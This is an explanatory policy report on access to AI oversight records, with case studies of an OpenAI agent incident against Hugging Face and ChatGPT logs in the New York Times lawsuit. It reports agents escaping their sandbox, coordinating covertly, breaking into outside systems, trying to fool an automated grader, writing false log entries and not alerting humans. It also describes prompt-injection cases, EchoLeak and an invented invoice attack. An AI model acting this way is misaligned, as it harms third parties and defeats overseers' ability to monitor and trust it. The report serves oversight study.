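# Who should be able to read AI oversight records, and what gets exposed

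## AI oversight records and the ways of limiting who reads them

An AI oversight record lets someone other than its author check how a company built an AI system, how people used it, or what it did. AI developers write most of these records because they hold most of the information. Cloud providers, businesses that use AI and governments write the rest. The three kinds that matter here are reports of incidents in which an AI system did harm, records of the computing power used in training, and logs of what AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using websites.

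AI oversight records cannot serve as a check on a company if nobody outside it sees them, but they may also contain a customer's bank details or working instructions for an attack. Deciding who may read them is already a practical problem, because AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### What the records contain

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a standard format for reporting incidents for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Their definition of harm covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal rights, and damage to property, communities or the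 environment.

Their report form has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are all optional. That makes sense for a form that bystanders should be able to fill in, but it means a valid report can omit which product caused the harm. Another optional field holds the steps to reproduce the incident, which would be about as useful to an attacker as to an engineer.

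Compute-use records show which chips a developer used and for how long. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic on a chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what a cloud provider's records can show: the hardware configuration, type of chip, chip-hours used, network layout and traffic, and power draw. Identity checks would add the customer's name, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. Most of this needs no new systems, because providers already collect a wide range of customer and usage data for billing and fraud detection, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a further step,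 a registry in which data centre operators would track the workloads they run.

These fields are tied together by simple arithmetic:

total operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 90 days at 40% of that peak, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU threshold. A regulator could therefore use the cloud provider's bill to check the developer's declared total, and a rival who obtained the bill could estimate the size of an unannounced model. The regulator's check is still mostly hypothetical. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

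Agent action logs are the bulkiest of the three. The log of one agent's run is a transcript of its instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep their standing instructions to the agent, the user's requests, any outside material the agent took in (such as a web page), the agent's reasoning, every action and response, and timestamps and identifiers. It also recommends keeping logs from the software that passes text and commands between the model and its tools.

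*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts and adds more fields for incidents in which someone attacks an agent. These include everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the chain of people or agents that delegated the task, messages between agents, and the login tokens the agent used. The paper distinguishes the freedom the designers allowed the agent from the freedom it had during the incident, and the tools it could have used from those it did use. It also recommends tamper-resistant storage, because a compromised agent may alter its own logs.

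The AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory may go unnoticed for longer than that. The relevant logs could then be deleted before anyone knows to read them.

### Four arrangements for reading

Under public disclosure, anyone may read the record. Under regulator-only disclosure, the record goes to a public authority, which must keep it confidential but may publish summaries. Under escrowed disclosure, the owner gives the sealed record to a custodian, who opens it to named readers only when a stated condition is met, such as a court order.

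A fourth arrangement, controlled access, has developed in practice. It lets chosen outsiders read the record under agreed terms while the owner keeps it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. (Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though legal definitions vary.) The developer Anthropic showed internal documents to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered its written and spoken questions about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Controlled access differs from escrow because the owner can still refuse. A developer can decline to renew a voluntary review, but once it has handed over a sealed record in escrow, whether the record is opened depends on the condition and the custodian.

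An arrangement can cover only part of a record. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies who may read each field, and sometimes gives different readers different versions of the same field. The European Commission's AI Office may obtain a model's training compute to at least two significant figures, while national authorities may obtain only the order of magnitude. Firms that build products on the model get no figure. For the training run above, the AI Office would see 3.1 × 10²⁵, national authorities would see 10²⁵, and the firms would see a blank.

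The authorities do not receive the form automatically either. The AI Office has to request particular items and state its legal basis and purpose. The code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, binds the recipients to confidentiality and encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of the form's contents.

Another way to limit access is to delay it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell auditors and regulators at once how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else a little later. Delay works for secrets that soon stop being sensitive, like a coming product launch, but does much less to protect a person's medical details.

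The last control is aggregation, which means publishing totals instead of individual reports. Totals can still reveal individual incidents. Suppose an authority publishes the number of incidents in each category but hides any category with fewer than five reports. A company that suspects a rival of having had one rare type of incident files four false reports of that type. If the category then appears with a count of five, the company can conclude that the rival reported one. Pustozerova and colleagues describe this general kind of attack, in which someone combines planted reports with published totals. Broader categories make the attack harder, but they also lump together incidents that an engineer would want to tell apart.

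### What wider reading can achieve, and what it can expose

One reason to let more people read oversight records is to check the developer. Outsiders can later hold the company to a published statement, though Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders often cannot verify it without access to the systems themselves. Readers with close access can find things that a published summary would not reveal. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This work required a skilled reader with permission, but no public release.

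Regulators need oversight too. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that an agency may prefer not to seek out incident reports if it expects them to reflect badly on its own work. It may also lack the expertise to understand the reports it gets. Ezell and colleagues see few existing ways to turn confidential investigations into public accountability, and propose partial releases or regular reports on trends.

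Helping the whole industry learn from an incident takes more detail than either of these. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions. The public notices described the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues argue that outsiders would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and documents on the repair to work out why the assistant complied and whether the repair was adequate. Warning the people affected has to be quick but takes far less detail, since they only need to know which product and data are affected and what to do now.

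Using reports to learn from mistakes also conflicts with using them to punish people. People report their own mistakes less readily to a body that can fine them. Wei and Heim find that systems built to serve both aims are rare, and suggest that governments may need separate ones. Hiding the reporter's name eases the fear of reprisal, but full anonymity means an investigator can't contact the reporter with further questions.

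Oversight records most clearly expose personal data, because users type private matters into AI systems and agents open private files. The records can also expose exploitable weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can usually describe the methods it uses to shape a model's behaviour without helping an attacker, but often cannot safely describe the specific monitors and filters that catch violations.

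Even routine fields in a record can reveal business and state secrets. Strategic leakage is what rivals or foreign states learn from a record about a developer's methods, resources or plans. A jump in the share of computing power that a company devotes to its own research could alert competitors and, Charnock and colleagues warn, push them to speed up their research. If the customer is a defence ministry, its name and chip-hours might be a state secret even with every technical detail removed.

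An honest account of a failure can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and Ezell and colleagues think that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents fully. A company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard for problems. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility that someone might attack a system to trigger a compulsory report and read the secrets in it, so they distinguish the evidence a company should log from the part it should disclose.

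### An invented incident, field by field

In the entry below, Larkfield AI is a made-up developer, Corvid 3 is its model, and Halden Freight is a haulage company that uses a Corvid agent to process invoices.

| Field | Invented entry | Who gains from reading it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 March 2026, 02:10–02:25 | Other firms searching their logs for the same attack | Halden's identity, if a reader matches the time to other news |
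| Model and version | Corvid 3, internal build 3.2b | Firms that run the same model | The existence of an unreleased version |
| Firm using the agent | Halden Freight | Halden's customers; the regulator | A Larkfield client; a company to sue |
| Harm | The agent e-mailed 1,240 customers' bank details to a stranger | The customers, who can alert their banks | Customers' names, if the report attaches the list |
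| Triggering text | Hidden instructions in a supplier's invoice, copied in full | Engineers defending other agents | An attack that others can reuse |
| Tool use | File search, export and e-mail, with commands and login token | Investigators rebuilding the sequence | The layout of Halden's systems; a possibly live login |
| Written reasoning | 40 pages of transcript | Investigators asking why the agent obeyed the invoice | Customer data; Larkfield's methods |
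| Human approval | Halden had switched it off in January | The regulator, insurers and courts | Evidence of negligence |
| Correction | Larkfield began scanning invoices on 20 March; two other products still lack the scan | Customers deciding whether to keep using the agent | Where the attack still works |
| Person reporting | A named Halden engineer | A regulator with follow-up questions | Someone whom Halden could punish |

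The OECD form has compulsory fields only for the harm and the person reporting. A public notice could give the harm, the model's public name and the month, which is enough for a warning. The triggering text could be published once Larkfield has repaired the other two products. The regulator has a good case for seeing the approval setting immediately. Investigators may need all 40 pages of the transcript, but perhaps only if Larkfield and Halden dispute the cause. An escrow agreement could make such a dispute a condition of access.

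Removing Halden's name from the public notice would give it only limited protection. If Halden writes to all 1,240 customers and the notice mentions a haulage company and 1,240 people, anyone with a letter that gives the number can tell that the notice is about Halden. What readers already know affects the success of de-identification, which means removing or changing details that show whom a record is about or who filed it.

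### Four questions for each case

The ten cases that follow include five from AI and five from older disclosure systems. Each faces the same questions:

1. Who could read the record? The answer covers the legal rule and also practical barriers, such as fees, a request procedure or the skill needed to make sense of the contents.
2. What leaked? Theft and accidental release count, and so do correct guesses that readers made from information released on purpose.
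3. What was missed? A harm may never have entered the record, or it may have sat there in front of people who did not notice it.
4. Did people report differently? They may have filed more reports, fewer, or the same number with less in them. The count alone can mislead, since a rise may come from more harm or from more candour.

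## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: agent logs read by outside investigators

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without open internet access. Some agents found ways to message one another and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

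The agents left a detailed record because they wrote out their reasoning as they worked and kept most of their messages in one place. OpenAI held nearly all of that record.

### What OpenAI's own staff saw

People inside OpenAI saw parts of the record well before the attack. According to the company's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. Responders traced a 27 June alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules, and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.

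OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster reaction. Full access to the logs therefore did not ensure a prompt response. The responders who looked at them in June understood roughly what the agents were doing and judged it tolerable. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

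OpenAI now monitors agents' written reasoning more widely, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has been able to confirm this, because the investigators' agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

### What the public could read

On 16 July, Hugging Face described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and, according to Lawfare, reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

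The early statements left out a lot. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described pressure from within the industry for a fuller explanation. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces. Hugging Face had to ask for these logs even though it was the victim.

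Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July. Its forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These records could show what the agents did once they reached Hugging Face, but not what they had discussed beforehand on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI's 37-page report filled in much of the chronology, in places to the minute. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared the documents and found that Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI had included neither. OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents. Its staff had shown examples of the agents' messages at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August, but the report included only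 a hypothetical message.

The report disclosed some details of interest to competitors. It described the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. It withheld the name of one affected company, calling it "Organization 1".

OpenAI chose to publish this much detail, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out. California's AI law did not require the company to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

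### The investigators' terms

On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, the evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
2. What prompts and instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the agents' key actions, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did that reasoning change?
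5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate agents collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. Wijk and colleagues describe the other terms as follows:

| Subject | Terms | Effect on the investigation |
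|---|---|---|
| People | Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR; Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, on contract to METR | Three people had to understand the work of 1,200 agents |
| Time | Two days on OpenAI's premises at first; six after OpenAI invited them back twice | Some of their analysis went unread |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | The window left out the message boards in May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI computing cluster on 19 July |
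| Logs | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning; 1.2 million message-board entries | The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Models | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol; no access to the main research model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers | They could not test how the main model behaved in other conditions |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data |
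| Money | No payment; free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 | They could afford to analyse the logs with AI |
| Publication | A right to describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information | OpenAI had the last word on what evidence the public saw |

The agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments, so the 1.2 million entries came to only a little over 70,000 messages and files once reassembled.

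METR had asked for more access in its general proposal, published just before the agreement. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. OpenAI granted the interviews and eventually most of the transcripts. It handled the questions about training itself and answered some of them in its own report.

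### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed a way to tell whether the selection was fair. They started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the first visit. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day.

The investigators checked the transcripts against the message board. If the transcripts covered the whole incident, every message on the board should appear in a transcript at the moment an agent wrote it. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and found the author of only three of the 15. A sample that small is weak evidence, since the transcripts could have contained anywhere from about 4% to 48% of the messages about the attack. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced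 a quarter of them. Adjusted for messages that the search had missed, this result implies that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

In response, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time a simple text search for the message board's name had selected the transcripts, which left much less room for selective disclosure. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the final set captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and that most of the missing activity was due to transcripts that broke off early or lost a stretch when a computer reset.

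One weakness of the test is that OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board. It made that copy on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they cannot rule it out.

On 3 August the investigators told OpenAI it could either assemble broader data or let them publish sooner with the gaps described, and OpenAI chose the faster option. It provided the fuller data only after the investigators' second draft reported that most of the relevant activity was missing. The investigators say their third and last visit substantially changed the report because they could finally see who had written and read each message. The voluntary arrangement worked well here, but it depended on OpenAI agreeing to that visit, which it could have declined.

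### The redaction summary statement

A reader who sees only the redacted version of a document cannot tell whether the missing words are a password or the main finding. Wijk and colleagues state near the top of their report that, except where they note it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the two sides then tried to agree on wording that told readers something was missing. If OpenAI had cut an important point and refused any wording that acknowledged the cut, the investigators could not have printed the point, but they could have changed the statement at the top to indicate that an important omission remained. An unchanged statement therefore means that the investigators judged there was no such omission.

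That assurance is useful but narrow, because it doesn't cover how important the acknowledged cuts are. For example, the investigators calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time on the board. They consider this too high and prefer a figure of 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons as intellectual property, so readers have to take the correction on trust.

OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell them from the agents' own words but can't check whether they are fair.

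The statement doesn't cover changes of emphasis. OpenAI commented on structure, clarity and tone as well as secrets, and the investigators made some edits in response. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers could reasonably trust their facts more than the severity of their language.

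METR's terms have varied between projects. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an openly released model under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published post. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, staff member Sato listed the types of material removed, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and stated that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. Readers can use such a list to judge whether a category of removed material matters to them, which they can't do with a general assurance.

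### What the outsiders added

The largest correction to OpenAI's account concerned the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions, and presents the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents had worked out, within hours of setting up the board, how to produce the answers, but lacked a way to make them look honestly earned. Most joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not switched that check on.

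The difference matters for prevention because a company that thinks its agents were stealing answers will guard the answers better, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them and were trying to deceive the grader. Platformer had repeated the answer-theft explanation since July and corrected it after reading the investigation. OpenAI mentions attempts to deceive its graders but kept the older explanation of the attack itself in its report. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's in advance.

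The outside investigators also looked for agents that tried to warn a human. They found that between three and six briefly considered it but none tried, even though agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task.

The outside investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries made by the agents themselves, so an unaltered log can still be false. The false entries they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different sets of logs, but the public cannot check. Tamper-evident storage would not settle the question either, because it reveals later changes to an entry but not whether the entry was false when written.

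### An AI model as the main reader

Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages by hand, though these passages were often hard to follow without their context. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was more than the investigators could absorb.

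Wijk and colleagues report that this sometimes went badly. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators worry that their examples may make the agents they studied look more benign, or better coordinated, than they were.

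GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using a second model from another developer, at least on a sample, would have been a sensible check, but it would have required either sending OpenAI's confidential logs to a competitor's system or running an open model on the premises.

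The investigators were short of time even with AI help. They ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but had no time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of them, which covered large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. OpenAI helped by raising their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the logs were published, other readers would probably face the same difficulty, since few newspapers or universities could spend $400,000 on a week of reading. But publication would let many groups divide the work and use different models.

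### A second use of negotiated access

METR had already tried a broader arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, see their written reasoning and review non-public evidence about the companies' controls. The report was about the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside an AI company. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some the agents faked results or hid what they had done.

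In the May project, METR first wrote a private report for each company, then published non-public evidence only with that company's approval. This gave the companies slightly more control than a right of redaction. They could keep evidence from the public by withholding approval, whereas in August OpenAI had to strike out a passage to do so.

The May report covered four companies, and its 44 incidents make it harder to blame OpenAI's methods or one badly designed test, as someone who read only the Hugging Face investigation might. But a periodic review can only cover events that happen before it closes. OpenAI dates the first post on its agents' message board to 12 May, and the attack came two months later.

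### Consent or subpoena

The investigators call their work an "excellent precedent" for independent study of such incidents. They cite OpenAI's openness in answering questions, the time its staff gave during a busy period, and the unredacted transcripts. They also worked quickly, arriving on the premises eight days after OpenAI's first public statement and publishing within another four weeks.

Several members of Congress were less satisfied. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI on 10 August to release the logs, and OpenAI had pointed him to its public documents and the outside investigation. Casar (2026) wrote back that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was "not public release". He also asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident, and what had happened to the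 stolen credentials and data.

Casar has a stronger case for releasing the prompt, which neither report printed, than for releasing the full transcripts. The transcripts may contain working attack methods, login details and data taken from Hugging Face, so publishing them whole would be reckless. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, as Forlini notes, so OpenAI's prompt would probably reveal little to an attacker. It would also help outsiders judge whether the instructions contributed to the behaviour.

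Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The investigators' statement about redactions does not address his complaint, because it covers only what mattered to their own conclusions and he was asking about the company's conduct. His request included internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions, with a deadline of 1 October, CyberScoop reported. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* cautions that his sixteen questions are not a subpoena.

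Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that could compel answers, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States and can demand documents and testimony. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Their proposed body would act only after defined triggers, and its investigation would be limited to the incident in question. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

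A subpoena would have helped most with the questions OpenAI excluded. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff let the June run continue, and could have traced what the agents did in OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of that last episode, which is arguably the most serious for the company itself. Legal powers would also remove investigators' fear of not being invited back.

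They would not make the transcripts easier to read. A federal agency would need the same computing power and much of the same expertise, which is presumably why Arnold and Llerena want it to work with groups like METR. The voluntary terms suited an inquiry into the agents' behavior but not one into OpenAI's own conduct, because the parties had agreed not to investigate that.

Disclosure increased in the months after the attack, though other pressures may explain it. Arnold and Llerena cite later reports that agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked third parties in separate incidents. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including compulsory written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web reported that researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites that the company had not disclosed. METR's president, Chris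 Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. On 20 October, METR published an outside review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report.

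## ChatGPT conversations handed over in the New York Times lawsuit

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack read OpenAI's agent transcripts on the company's premises, with its consent. In a copyright lawsuit, however, a court has made OpenAI give its opponents access to millions of conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York now handles all the cases together. The publishers wanted the conversation logs to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work.

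### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused a blanket order and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI would not say whether it would do so without a court order. In an *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang therefore told the company to preserve and segregate every log it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

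District Judge Sidney Stein, who hears objections to Wang's rulings, left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. On that reasoning, deleted chats should be kept because they may contain evidence of infringement.

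The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats from 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI (2025) said this was limited data from April to September 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. A chat that someone in Texas deleted in June 2025 could therefore still be on file.

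### How the sample reached 20 million

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The size mattered because the publishers estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations bear on their claims, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, so at the low end it would hold about eight relevant chats a month. With an average of eight, the count for a given month could be as low as three or as high as fourteen by chance alone, which makes it hard to tell whether copying rose or fell.

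The sample comes from consumer accounts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) lists business, education and API customers as unaffected.

OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, while the publishers wanted the whole sample. In her *Order* of 7 November, Wang sided with the publishers. In December she refused to reconsider and extended access to the authors. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026.

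The plaintiffs' legal teams and the experts they hire may read the sample under the protective order, the confidentiality rules that already covered evidence in the combined cases. OpenAI adds technical controls, which its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says are designed to stop the Times copying or printing data not directly relevant to the case. The arrangement resembles controlled access, except that a court imposed it. The users whose chats are in the sample had no opportunity to object.

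### Whether the other 99.99% matters

OpenAI mainly objected that almost all of the conversations have nothing to do with the publishers. OpenAI (2025) listed things people discuss with ChatGPT, such as letters to a partner, immigration status and personal finances. About two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that its de-identification process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but isn't designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone. It also noted that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models.

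OpenAI offered instead to search the sample for the publishers' names and for runs of words from their articles, and to hand over the matching chats in full. For the other chats, the publishers would get only metadata and classifiers, which are automatic labels for what a chat is about.

Wang held that the unrelated chats were relevant too, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles is lawful "fair use". A court weighing that defence may want to know what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. Wang also thought the burden on users would be minimal. Stein relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

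OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people on those calls because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to the company, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026). He also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome way to gather evidence. His ruling is fairly narrow because he had to decide only whether Wang's orders were clearly wrong or contrary to law. Other judges may still adopt its reasoning. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, has since cited a recent decision there for the view that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in such conversations, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

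OpenAI had a good argument for withholding the text of conversations, since measuring how people ordinarily use ChatGPT takes counts, and nobody needs to read a stranger's immigration questions to count them. But its alternative required the publishers to trust OpenAI's searches and labels, and that trust soon declined.

### Too many redactions, and more logs

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, made using an AI redaction tool with extra layers added. According to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026), Judge Wang called the result "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it with fewer redactions. The second version arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that it still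 hides some of their own names and web domains, which they needed to search for.

On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied books and articles. They may therefore show more copying than later chats.

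In July the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They allege that:

- OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no system for searching a large set of logs, although it had already built search tools.
- It had assembled the 78 million conversations by June 2023 and already de-identified them.
- It kept deleting logs after the preservation order, so that more than a million conversations chosen for the sample disappeared. OpenAI put others in their place, and replaced another 731,402 after a processing error.
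- The replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched live news articles to answer a question.

OpenAI denies obstructing the case. In MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it spent producing evidence. It had also told the publishers in May that they had been able to inspect the 78 million chats since April 2025. By early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the parties were waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

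If the allegation about missing chats is true, the sample has exposed many people who have nothing to do with the case and still lacks some of the evidence it was collected to provide.

### Why removing names protects so little

A conversation can identify its writer even if it doesn't include a name. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that she is a nurse with twins in a town of 20,000 people. If half the residents are women, one woman in 100 is a nurse, and one in 50 of those nurses has twins, only two people fit the description. Redacting the town helps, but a later question about a closed bridge or a local school can reveal it.

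The best-known failure of this kind came in August 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to use. AOL had replaced each username with a number, but two New York Times reporters identified one customer from her searches in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006). She had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

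AOL had grouped months of searches under each user's number, whereas the ChatGPT sample takes scattered conversations. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats, a sample of 20 million would contain one in a thousand, so a person with 1,000 chats would have one in the sample on average. That protects users, but a single chat can contain a lot. The Decoder reports that the logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords.

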